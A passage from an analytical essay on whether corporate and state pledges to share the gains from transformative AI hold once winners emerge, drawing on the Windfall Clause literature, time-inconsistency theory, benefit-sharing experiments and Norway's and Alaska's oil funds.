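# Whether promises to share the gains from transformative AI survive once the winners are known

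## What has been promised, and when is a winner known?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. If it comes, much of the money may go to a few places, because a small number of companies, most of them in the United States or China, build the most capable models. The winner is whichever company or state ends up with an outsized share of the gains. Benefit sharing means giving part of those gains to people or states outside the winning company or state, as money, ownership, access or resources.

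Companies and governments have endorsed benefit sharing for about a decade. They made most of their promises when nobody knew who would have anything to share, and when making a promise required very little sacrifice. It is unclear whether they will keep those promises once somebody has the money.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research institute GovAI, distinguish three forms that sharing can take:

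- **Resources:** what goes into building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model.
- **Access:** use of the finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or models that anyone may download.
- **Profits:** a part of the financial proceeds, out of company earnings or a state's tax revenue.

In a shorter piece with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples. Several states could run a common pool of computing power, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. A company could charge less in poorer countries. A global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends across borders.

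These forms differ in how easily the giver can stop. A company can quickly close an account or raise a price, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use recipients' dependence on such access to pressure them. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A share of profits falls due every year, so the payer has a yearly chance to reconsider. Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing is needed at all, because markets may spread AI widely by themselves. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. This is a fair objection to sharing access but a much weaker one to sharing profits, since a person can use a model every day and own no part of what it earns.

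### From a principle to a contract

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the principle holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in 2017 and which *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) quotes, repeat this almost word for word and add that the economic prosperity AI creates should benefit everyone. Neither statement specified an amount, a date or a recipient. Bostrom had also mentioned in passing that a firm might adopt a "windfall clause", and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the remark into a proposal that AI firms commit to donating a significant part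 of any extremely large future profits. The proposal is clearly connected to Bostrom's principle. Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe, who helped write it, also wrote with Bostrom, and the interviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* introduced the clause as an attempt to serve the common good principle.

O'Keefe and colleagues call the clause an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that it should be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning such profits. *Ex ante* refers to the time before anyone knows who has won, and *ex post* to the time after.

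The case for acting early draws on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people agree on a division before they know which share will be theirs. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply it to AI in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and most people benefit less from each additional dollar than from the one before. Under those conditions, they argue, nearly everyone does better with an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. They make the same case about power. Most people would much prefer certain control over their own life to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none, even though both options average one life. So a purely selfish actor has reason to commit to sharing, as long as it could still turn out to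 be the loser when it commits.

According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter, however, ignorance about who will gain is greatest early on, when few people think the matter important enough to negotiate over. Perhaps the most anyone can get then is agreement on a broad principle. One participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion expected everybody to favor the common good principle beforehand, but thought any party that pulled ahead would be unlikely to share.

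### How much has left the promiser's hands

A promise is easier to judge by what its maker has already given up than by how generous it sounds. A commitment device is an arrangement that leaves a promise's maker worse off for breaking it, or makes breaking it impossible. The commitment behind promises about AI ranges from almost none to substantial.

A public statement commits a company to the least. OpenAI's charter has "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind describes its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Dennis and colleagues cite both as evidence of how central sharing is to the companies' stated aims. A company that abandons such a statement suffers some embarrassment, but it owes nobody a particular sum and cannot be sued for one.

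A contract gives someone other than the promisor a right to enforce the promise. An early example in AI came in 2019, when OpenAI became a "capped-profit" company whose investors accepted a limit on their returns. OpenAI gave up the cap in 2025. The Windfall Clause would also be a contract, between an AI firm and a body that receives and distributes the money. But the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it by agreement, and the people it was supposed to benefit may not be parties.

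A statute or treaty moves the decision from the company to one or more states. The clearest AI example is corporate income tax, which already claims part of any AI company's taxable profits. However, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Windfall Clause*, the full-length report on the proposal, that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. The nearest equivalent among states that Dennis and colleagues describe is the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue could host talks on benefit sharing, but agreeing to hold it does not oblige any member to pay.

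Statutes are hard to place in this order. A statute binds a company more tightly than a contract does, because the company cannot negotiate its way out, but it binds the state that wrote it rather loosely, since the legislature can generally repeal it.

A giver gives up the most control when it has already transferred an asset. If it also has no legal power to take the asset back, the transfer is irrevocable. Releasing a model openly is close to irrevocable in practice, whatever the license says, because other people have copies on their own machines. As a financial example, O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google, which announced when it filed to go public in 2004 that it would give roughly 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and followed through in 2005. A far larger example within AI is the OpenAI shares that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held since the company's 2025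 restructuring. The foundation also appoints the company's board, however, so one can reasonably question how fully those shares have been separated from the company.

The size of a promise is separate from its firmness. Google's 1 percent pledge was firm but small. The mission statements cover everyone alive without committing anyone to pay anything.

### Knowing the winner by degrees

Uncertainty about who will win the AI race has been shrinking for years, faster for some parties than for others, and no single moment will end it. Bostrom and colleagues, in a paper they first drafted in 2016, already acknowledged that some places were less likely than others to produce advanced AI. By January 2025, Dennis and colleagues could name the United States and China as the main states with leading AI companies, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Governments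 elsewhere already had a fair idea that they would be asking others for a share of the gains.

Much of the remaining doubt about which companies would win went away in 2026. In May a funding round valued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 at a price that implied a value of $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, had listed in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion. OpenAI was still private. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion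 for a round that sources called a bridge to a listing. According to 杨, its finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027.

Investors have a short list but have not settled on a winner. *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, as the company was joining a large stock index. With about 18 billion shares, its market value changed by about half a trillion dollars in seven days. If investors were confident of the outcome, the price would not move so much. The biggest gains could still go to a chipmaker, since several of the companies that supply or compete with the AI developers are worth more than any of them. The Straits Times put Apple at $5.1 trillion, Microsoft at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, at $3.6 trillion.

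A high share price is also a guess about future profits, and current profits are far below the scale that the promises had in view. O'Keefe and colleagues put the threshold for a windfall at annual profits of around 1 percent of the world's economic output. World output was about $81 trillion in 2017, according to the figure that Bostrom and colleagues use, so even by that old figure a firm would need annual profits of about $810 billion. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Four quarters like Anthropic's would bring in $68 billion before any costs, about a twelfth of the threshold. A trillion dollars divided among everyone on Earth is almost $122 each, according to The Straits Times. Divided the same way, Anthropic's entire value at the end of its first day of trading would be a one-time payment of a little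 over $210 per person.

Even partial knowledge of who will win can change what a promise costs. In the 2020 report on the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues considered a firm that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of making enormous profits from 2060 onward, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting the future at 10 percent a year, they calculated that the promise cost the firm about $649 million in expectation, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. A board could agree to that fairly easily. But if the chance of winning were 10 percent and payments began in nine years instead of forty-one, the same method would put the cost at about $189 billion. These two inputs are only illustrative, but they raise the cost almost three hundredfold while the firm is still nine times likelier to lose than to win. A firm may therefore be tempted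 to reconsider its promise well before it receives any windfall.

A listing also determines who would pay for a promise to share future profits. When a small private company makes such a promise, most of the people who would pay for it do not own shares yet. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's owners now include everyone who bought shares in a public offering that raised about $93.5 billion, as well as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies that bought about $26 billion of shares in a private sale. These buyers could take any existing promise into account, but a new or larger one would take away part of what they have already paid for.

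### Why oil money is a useful comparison

No company has yet held an AI windfall of the size these promises describe, so evidence on whether such promises last has to come from elsewhere, including a few cases in corporate history. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits on uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the people of the Congo, for whom the money was meant, had no say.

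States have left a much longer record. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns, and a resource fund is one that saves income from oil, gas or minerals. Most of these funds have a deposit rule, which fixes how much the state must pay in, and a withdrawal rule, which fixes how much it may take out. A raid takes or redirects money against the purpose or the rules under which the state set it aside. Some funds also create a claimant group, people who receive or expect payments and so have a reason to defend the fund. The sums are large enough to make a raid tempting. O'Keefe and colleagues cited these funds as a precedent in 2020, when sovereign wealth funds of all kinds held more than $8 trillion. Norway's fund held over $1 trillion of that, and its stated aim is to let current and future generations benefit from the country's oil.

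The resemblance to AI is in the order of events. A very large gain arrives, or is about to, and those in charge promise early on to save or share it. Years later, the money is available, and other people are in power and want to spend it.

Resource funds differ from promises about AI in some important ways. They belong to governments and serve those governments' own citizens, whereas much of the discussion about AI concerns foreigners, who cannot vote out whoever made the promise. Money usually flows into a resource fund every year, without first having to pass a threshold as high as the Windfall Clause's. An AI company can move some of its business abroad, while an oil field stays under the law of one state. And a government that sets up a resource fund generally knows already that it has the oil, though it cannot know who will be in office in twenty years. We can therefore learn little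 from resource funds about whether rivals will strike a bargain before they know who will win, but a good deal about whether promises can hold after the money arrives and the people who made them have left office.

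## Why would a sincere promise to share be broken later?

People can break a promise that they fully meant when they made it, even if their values haven't changed. The usual explanation is time inconsistency, which occurs when a plan that was best for its maker when adopted is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account, and the two economists won the Nobel Prize in 2004 partly for this work.

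One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away and the government would have no houses to protect. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. Patents raise the same difficulty. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government canceled the patent and let everyone use the invention.

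Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that later policymakers will choose in the same way. The best overall plan usually fails this test because part of its value comes from what people do in the expectation that the government will follow it, and they have already done it by the time the government has to act. Kydland and Prescott add that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that people's interests need not conflict either, since the problem appears even in a society of identical households.

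A pledge to share the gains from AI resembles a patent in this respect. Before anyone has won, the pledge can bring a company benefits such as goodwill from regulators, recruits who like its mission, or similar pledges from its rivals. Once the company has won, it has already had most of those benefits but still has to pay. It also has a conflict of interest that Stokey's households do not, because it keeps any money it doesn't share.

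### Ten parties and one prize

Suppose ten parties each hold 10 units of wealth and have a one in ten chance of winning a single prize of 1,000. They consider a pledge under which the winner gives half the prize to the other nine, about 55.6 each. Suppose also that their utility, the economist's measure of how well off someone is, rises with the logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth is then worth the same, so going from 10 to 20 is as good as going from 500 to 1,000.

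Without the pledge, a party's expected utility is 0.1 × ln(1,010) + 0.9 × ln(10), or about 2.76. With the pledge it is 0.1 × ln(510) + 0.9 × ln(65.6), or about 4.39.

| | No pledge | Pledge kept |
|---|---|---|
| Winner ends with | 1,010 | 510 |
| Each loser ends with | 10 | 65.6 |
| Expected utility | 2.76 | 4.39 |
| Certain wealth that would be equally good | about 16 | about 80 |
| Expected wealth | 110 | 110 |

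All ten parties sign, and they are right to. Once one of them wins, it can pay and end up with 510, or refuse and end up with 1,010. Its preferences haven't changed since it signed, but it now knows that it will never need the insurance and that it would gain 500 by refusing.

The last row of the table shows that expected wealth is 110 with or without the pledge, so a risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about the average amount it will receive, gains nothing by signing. Many people who own shares in large companies are close to risk-neutral about which company wins, because they own some of each. An investor with a tenth of all ten parties collects 100 from the prize whoever wins it, and the pledge only moves money between that investor's own holdings. If the pledge sends the money to outsiders, as the Windfall Clause would, the same investor collects only 50. The insurance argument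 is therefore stronger for states and for founders with most of their wealth in one company than for widely held companies.

The difference also affects how long parties support a pledge as the race becomes clearer. A party with logarithmic utility prefers the pledge until its chance of winning passes about 73 percent, while a risk-neutral party prefers to leave as soon as its chance exceeds one in ten. So a company that maximizes expected profit could want to leave a scheme like this one once it is slightly ahead of the average, even though it is still very likely to lose.

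The example also makes benefit sharing look easier than it would be in practice, because everyone who receives money could have won and had to pay instead. Most of the world's people have no chance of winning, so they cannot offer a leading company any insurance in return. Their claim has to rest on the company's conscience, the law, or something else the company needs from them.

### How large a promise can a penalty support?

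The winner in the example refuses because refusing is free. Suppose instead that it expects breaking the pledge to cost it an amount C. To find C, multiply each possible consequence by its probability and add up the results: court awards, fines, lost customers, employees who resign, the winner's own discomfort. If the prize is W and the pledged share is s, keeping the promise costs sW. A winner that cares only about its final wealth will keep the promise if

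sW ≤ C, or equivalently s ≤ C/W.

A pledge will be kept only if the amount owed is no more than the winner expects to lose by breaking it. An expected loss of 100 can support a pledge of up to 10 percent of a prize of 1,000, but only 1 percent of a prize of 10,000. A pledge of half the prize would require an expected loss of at least 500 with the smaller prize and 5,000 with the larger one.

Promises to share the gains from AI are less likely to hold when the gains are large, because some of the consequences of breaking them do not get much worse as the prize grows. Abandoning a mission statement is probably not a hundred times more embarrassing for a company with a hundred times the profits. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, the percentage a firm owes would also rise with its profits, so the consequences would have to grow even faster than profits to deter a breach.

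Legal damages grow with the prize, but that alone does not give the winner enough reason to keep its promise. If a court would order the winner to pay only what it owes, sW, and the winner puts the chance of such an order at 60 percent, then breaking the promise costs it 0.6 × sW on average. That is less than sW whatever the size of the prize. The court would have to award at least 1.67 times the debt to make refusal unprofitable.

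A small pledge is worth more than a large one if people expect only the small one to be kept. With an expected breach cost of 100, the ten parties could adopt a 10 percent pledge, which would give each loser about 11 and raise expected utility from 2.76 to about 3.43. A 50 percent pledge that everyone expects the winner to break would leave expected utility at 2.76, the same as with no pledge.

The hope of future dealings can keep people to a promise even without a penalty for breaking it. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988) analyzes an employer that insures a worker against swings in the market wage, when either can walk away at any time. In the best arrangement that both will stick to, the wage stays constant until one side would do better by leaving, and then moves just enough to keep that side in. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient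 Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) analyzes two people with fluctuating incomes who insure each other without a court to enforce the deal. If they care enough about the future, they can share the risk completely. Otherwise they can share only part of it, and someone who has just had a good year keeps more.

The ten parties could do the same if they held their lottery repeatedly. Suppose that they spend everything after each round and start the next one with 10 again, and that a winner who refuses to pay loses its place in the scheme forever. Refusing raises the winner's utility by 0.68 once and lowers its expected utility by 1.62 in each later round. The winner will therefore pay as long as it thinks each round has at least a 30 percent chance of being followed by another. This condition is easy to meet in farming villages or labor markets, where bad years return. It may be hard to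 meet with transformative AI, because people worry that somebody will win once and stay ahead, and a company with a permanent lead has no future bad luck to insure against.

### When power moves from one side to the other

A party can have less to lose by breaking an agreement than it did when it made it, even if the prize is no larger than expected. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens to foreign mining and oil companies and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, a foreign company can demand generous terms because the host government needs its money and skill. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the concession. This can happen even if both sides want the same things as before, because the government now needs the company less.

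With AI, power could move toward the company. A growing AI developer needs sites and electricity for data centers, chips, skilled staff, customers and investors. Those who supply them can ask for a share of the gains in return. If the company's own systems later do most of its work and its profits pay for further growth, it will need fewer of these things, and in the extreme case even courts might be unable to compel it. The public would lose its leverage once it had granted the permits and the company had finished building, much as Vernon's mining companies lost theirs once they had spent their money.

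Whoever controls the state cannot sign an enforceable contract about how they will use that control, because nobody stronger exists to enforce it. Daron Acemoglu makes this argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) to explain why the Coase theorem does not carry over to politics. According to the theorem, people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who holds which rights at the start. But a ruler cannot credibly promise to compensate citizens later, and citizens cannot credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has stepped down, so some deals that would benefit everyone never happen.

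Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could commit and even when using a commitment required the players to redistribute political power. For AI, this suggests that a party may first have to give up some control to make its promise believable. Acemoglu's argument applies fully to governments that promise to share AI gains, but it applies to companies only to the extent that they can influence, resist or escape the governments that enforce their contracts.

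### New people and new readings

The people who have to keep a promise are often not the people who made it. By the time a windfall arrives, founders may have retired or lost control of the board, and an election may have replaced the ministers who signed an agreement. Kydland and Prescott argued that good plans fail because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their decisions affect people today. A new chief executive who never faced the risk that the pledge insured against, and got no credit for announcing it, sees it as a large expense that a predecessor took on.

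Those in charge can also reinterpret a promise instead of openly breaking it. If the winner in the example owes half of its "profit" and may deduct 800 in expenses, it owes 100 instead of 500. It might spend the money on new data centers and report little profit, or pay in full to a foundation that it controls. Words such as "benefit" and "humanity" leave even more room for reinterpretation. *Conformity, Reciprocity and the Sense of Justice* (Sacconi and Faillo, 2008) notes that reputation is a fragile safeguard because it is hard to tell whether somebody has honored a commitment in circumstances that nobody foresaw or that outsiders cannot observe.

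Incentives can change, power can shift, decision makers can be replaced and promises can be reinterpreted, all at the same time, but these problems need different remedies. A large penalty deals with changed incentives as long as somebody can still impose it. If power is likely to shift, it is safer to transfer the money or shares before the recipients lose their leverage. A promise that has to outlast its makers must bind the company or state itself, not only the people who run it. The best protection against reinterpretation is probably a plain formula applied by an outside body. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommended simple, easily understood rules so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them.

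### When changing the terms is justified

Changing a promise can be justified, because people who make promises about transformative AI know very little about the world in which they will have to keep them. The money might be more useful as medical care or computing power than as cash, the body meant to distribute it might have become corrupt, or the company might need some of it to prevent an accident. A rule that allowed no changes could oblige everyone to do something nobody still wanted. Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that could be changed, but only slowly and with difficulty except in emergencies. For instance, Congress could pass rules on taxes and money that take effect only after two years.

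A winner who wants to keep the money can always find a respectable reason to revise the terms. One way to tell a justified revision from an excuse is to ask what the parties have learned since they signed. If they have learned that the prize is smaller than they expected, or that the planned form of payment would hurt its recipients, a revision can be justified, because all ten parties would have wanted the pledge to account for this and could have said so when they wrote it. If they have learned only which of them won, that justification doesn't apply, because the pledge was meant to hold whoever won.

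A pledge is also more secure if changing it requires the recipients' consent, because a change they accept is probably an improvement or at least a fair trade. If the winner can change it alone, the recipients can only hope it will be kept. A compulsory delay before a pledge can be weakened also helps, provided that the delay is long compared with the race. If the delay is two years, a company that wants to weaken its pledge by the time it wins has to decide while it may still lose. If it decides after its lead is secure, the delay only postpones the recipients' loss by two years.

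Any balance between commitment and flexibility risks making a promise too rigid or too loose, and the right balance depends on which mistake would be worse. When the gain is enormous and possibly permanent, a somewhat too rigid promise seems the smaller risk, because a generous winner can always give more than it owes.

### A model in which firms stay with their pledge

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) make a more hopeful argument in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They conclude that firms which join a windfall clause early will rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. The reason is safety, which the ten-party example leaves out.

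The analysis starts from an existing model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. A firm with only a narrow lead has to neglect safety to stay in front. If the leading firm's capability exceeds its nearest rival's by Δ, and losing to a rival is a fraction e as bad as a disaster, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

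A windfall clause makes losing less bad for a firm, because part of the prize goes to good causes rather than to a rival. Firms then compete less fiercely and take more care. The leader gives up some of the prize but improves the chance that there will be a prize at all. In this model, the clause is most attractive when the race is most dangerous, for example when there are many competitors.

However, firms must care where the money goes. Bova and colleagues measure this with "donation enmity", which is 0 if a firm likes giving the prize away as much as keeping it, and 1 if giving it away is as bad as a disaster. Their main example has two firms, e is 0.5, and each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Both firms gain by pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. A firm at 0.4 gets 60 percent as much satisfaction from giving everything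 away as from keeping everything. Some founders may feel that way, but it is a lot to expect of a listed company. If donation enmity were 1, the clause would not make the race any safer.

To argue that pledges last, Bova and colleagues compare early clauses, which firms choose before they know their capabilities, with late clauses, which they choose afterward. Let s be the safety level the leader would choose without any clause. They show that if s is below 1, the leader will accept some late clause whenever donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + s), which is always above 0.5. They argue that because firms are often more willing to join late than early, firms that joined early would lose a lot by leaving.

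This conclusion goes further than the model supports, because a leader that would accept some clause will not necessarily keep the one it has already signed. By the same formulas, a leader that has pledged the whole prize prefers the pledge to having none only if its donation enmity is at most 1 − s. With a donation enmity of 0.4, it would rather leave whenever s is above 0.6. In the two-firm illustration this happens about 72 percent of the time, and in 56 percent of all cases the leader is so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without a clause. The leader wants to leave much less often when the firms are closer together, because a close rival gives it a reason to stay that disappears as its victory becomes certain. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, it wants to leave 16 percent of the time.

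Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a leader would want to weaken a strong early clause, and this might not reduce safety. A leader with an s of 0.8 and a donation enmity of 0.4 would be fully safe after pledging only 29 percent of the prize. But the causes that were expecting all of it, which have no part in the negotiation, would lose 71 percent.

The model also covers only the race itself. It examines whether a firm would leave the clause while others are still competing, and assumes that whoever wins will pay. Bova and colleagues say the largest concern is whether firms will honor their commitments. They respond that firms have so much to gain from a clause that they have a strong incentive to find ways to make it credible. That incentive is a good reason to build enforcement early, but it does not enforce the promise after the race. By then, the leader has already benefited from the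 extra safety the clause provided, and it is in the same position as the winner of the 1,000.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models broken promises directly. Simulated developers choose whether to promise each other that they will work safely. Some promise and then cheat, and their partners or an outside institution can punish them by slowing them down. Developers who never promised go unpunished. As developers imitated successful strategies over many rounds, voluntary commitments backed by these sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races studied. The promises concern safety, not money, and they work because someone can still punish a cheater during the race.

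### Promises behind a veil of ignorance in the laboratory

The strongest evidence against a purely selfish account of promising comes from an experiment with people. Sacconi and Faillo put 150 University of Trento students in groups of three, and each group divided €12. Two active players each asked for €3, €4 or €6. The third player had no say and received whatever remained, which was nothing if both active players asked for €6. The students first played without any agreement, taking each role in turn, and 89 of the 150 asked for €6 both times they were active.

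They then joined new groups and voted on a rule for dividing the money before they knew their roles. A group that failed to agree unanimously could not play the last round. The rule was not binding. Of the 50 groups, 32 chose equal thirds and 15 chose to give the active players everything. A student who cared only about average winnings had no reason to prefer one rule over the other, because both pay €4 per person on average.

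The students then learned their roles and played for money again, anonymously and with no penalty for ignoring the rule. In the groups that had chosen equal thirds, 43 of the 64 active players kept to it, although asking for €6 would have earned each of them €2 more. Of the 85 active players who had asked for €6 at least once before the vote, 32 now asked for €4. These results are hard to reconcile with the ten-party example, in which the winner refuses whenever refusing carries no penalty. Agreeing to a fair rule apparently gives many people a reason to follow it even without a penalty.

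People's willingness to keep an agreement seems to depend on what they expect of others. Of the 43 students who kept to equal thirds, 42 predicted that the other active player would too, and of the 21 who did not, 16 predicted that the other player would also break the agreement. Sacconi and Faillo interpret this as a conditional willingness to conform, close to what Rawls called a sense of justice. But the students stated their predictions just after making their own choices, so some may have predicted a breach to excuse their own. If the interpretation is right, a public breach by one AI company could make the others less likely to keep their pledges, even if their own incentives had not changed.

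The small stakes limit how far this result carries over. Keeping their word was worth at least €2 to the students who kept it, so C in the breach condition includes a personal cost of at least that much. Nobody has tested whether this cost grows with a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The students were also spending their own money, whereas a board answers to shareholders who may never have agreed to the promise.

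*The social contract in the lab* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) examines what happens when a group's membership changes after it has agreed on a rule. In the experiment, 332 students in Milan and Trento played in groups of four. Three active players each asked for 15, 18 or 20 tokens from a pool of 60, each worth €0.50, and the fourth player received the rest. Some groups played without an agreement. Others voted on a rule behind a veil of ignorance and stayed together. In the remaining groups, the experimenters moved one active player to a different group after the vote and told that player which rule the new group had chosen. In some of these groups, the existing members also learned which rule the newcomer had voted for.

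People who joined a group whose agreement they had no part in making were less likely to comply with it, even when they had approved the same rule with their old group earlier in the session. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice*, a later review of these experiments, reports significantly higher compliance when the people who divide the money also made the agreement. The directors and ministers who eventually control an AI windfall may take office many years after the promise, and may never have approved any such rule.

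## How did Norway and Alaska protect their oil money?

Alaska's voters put a promise to save oil money in the state constitution in 1976, and Norway's parliament put its promise in an ordinary law in 1990. Most of the politicians who now decide how to use the money took office long afterward. Both funds have survived and grown, even though a simple majority in Norway's parliament could vote to spend its fund at any time. Alaska also promised its residents a yearly payment from the fund's income, based on a formula in state law. The formula is still in state law, but in 2025 residents received only about a quarter of the amount due under it.

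### Norway's fund and the state budget

Norway began producing oil in the early 1970s and created the Government Petroleum Fund, now the Government Pension Fund Global, in 1990. NBIM, the arm of the central bank that manages the fund, explains in *The history* that parliament wanted money in reserve in case the oil price fell or the rest of the economy shrank. Parliament also expected an aging population to cost more just as oil income declined.

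The fund then stayed empty for six years. Until 1996 the state's oil income went straight back into the budget, according to a case study by the Centre for Public Impact. The Local's *How did a nation of 5.3 million people end up* puts the first deposit, in May 1996, at less than two billion kroner, about $305 million. By October 2026 the fund held almost 23 trillion kroner, or four million per inhabitant, according to *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* (2026) in the Croatian business daily Poslovni dnevnik.

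Norway puts all of its petroleum income into the fund: taxes on oil companies, profits from the state's own stakes in oil and gas fields, and dividends from the oil company it partly owns. The government withdraws money to cover what the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund* calls the non-oil budget deficit, the gap between what the state spends and what it collects from everything except petroleum. The ministry's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, a chapter of the national budget, forecasts 664 billion kroner of petroleum income and a non-oil deficit of 488 billion for 2025, leaving 176 billion of that income in the fund. For 2026, it forecasts 521 billion of income and a deficit of 452 billion, leaving 69 billion.

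The deposit rule is therefore less strict than it sounds. Norway deposits 100 percent of its oil income in the fund, but it can withdraw all of it in the same year, as it effectively did before 1996. The arrangement does prevent a government from appearing to save while it borrows the same amount elsewhere, because the fund grows from oil only when the state as a whole spends less than it takes in.

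Investment returns have since overtaken oil as the main source of the fund's wealth. By the end of 2025, petroleum had contributed 5,420 billion kroner after withdrawals and management costs, while investments had returned 13,457 billion, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*. The ministry expected the fund to earn 461 billion kroner in interest, dividends and similar income in 2026, slightly more than the transfer to the budget.

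Norway's *Government Pension Fund Act* restricts the fund in two ways. First, the manager must invest the money outside Norway and in foreign currency. This keeps oil money from driving up Norwegian prices and wages, and it prevents ministers from using the fund to rescue a struggling shipyard or buy a stake in a friend's company. Second, the capital may only go to the central government budget, and only if the Storting, Norway's parliament, passes a resolution. A politician who wants oil money for a project therefore has to request it in the same budget as schools, hospitals and tax cuts.

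These provisions don't limit how much the Storting can take from the fund. An earlier text of the act, the Norwegian government's *Provisions on the Management of the Government Pension Fund*, states that the fund has no rights of its own and cannot sue or be sued. Nobody could therefore go to court on the fund's behalf if the Storting voted to empty it.

### A spending guideline of 4 percent, then 3

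A political guideline from 2001 limits withdrawals. Over time, governments should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. If they do that and the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The ministry first put this return at 4 percent a year and lowered it to 3 percent from the 2018 budget onward. On a fund of 20,500 billion kroner, which the ministry assumed for the start of 2026, the change reduces the normal yearly withdrawal from 820 billion to 615 billion.

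Lowering the limit on spending from Norway's oil fund from 4 to 3 percent probably constrained politicians less than it seems, because spending was already below 3 percent several years earlier. AmCham Norway's *Norway Heats Up as Wealth Fund Nears $1 Trillion*, a report from the change of government in 2013, says that the outgoing Labor government planned to use 135 billion kroner in the following year and could have used another 54 billion within the guideline. Those numbers imply a fund of about 4,700 billion kroner and spending of about 2.9 percent. Politicians rarely cut their own allowance by a quarter, so the reduction seems to contradict the theory that promises weaken once the money has arrived, but the earlier spending makes it weaker evidence against that theory.

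The guideline applies to average spending over time, so governments may exceed it in a crisis and should stay below it in ordinary times. The ministry estimates that spending 2.7 percent in normal years will keep the average at 3 percent. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the government planned to use 4.2 percent instead of 2.6, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway to Double Oil Money Spending and Expects Economic Slow Down* (2020). By 2024 the figure was back at 2.6 percent.

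In kroner, however, spending has grown enormously. The guideline applies to the amounts below, which exclude business-cycle effects and one-time items, so they can differ a good deal from the actual transfer in a given year.

| Budget year | Oil money used, billion kroner | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (outgoing government's proposal) | 135 | about 2.9% |
| 2024 | 410 | 2.6% |
| 2026 (revised in May) | 579 | 2.7% |
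| 2027 (after the budget deal) | 616 | about 2.7% |

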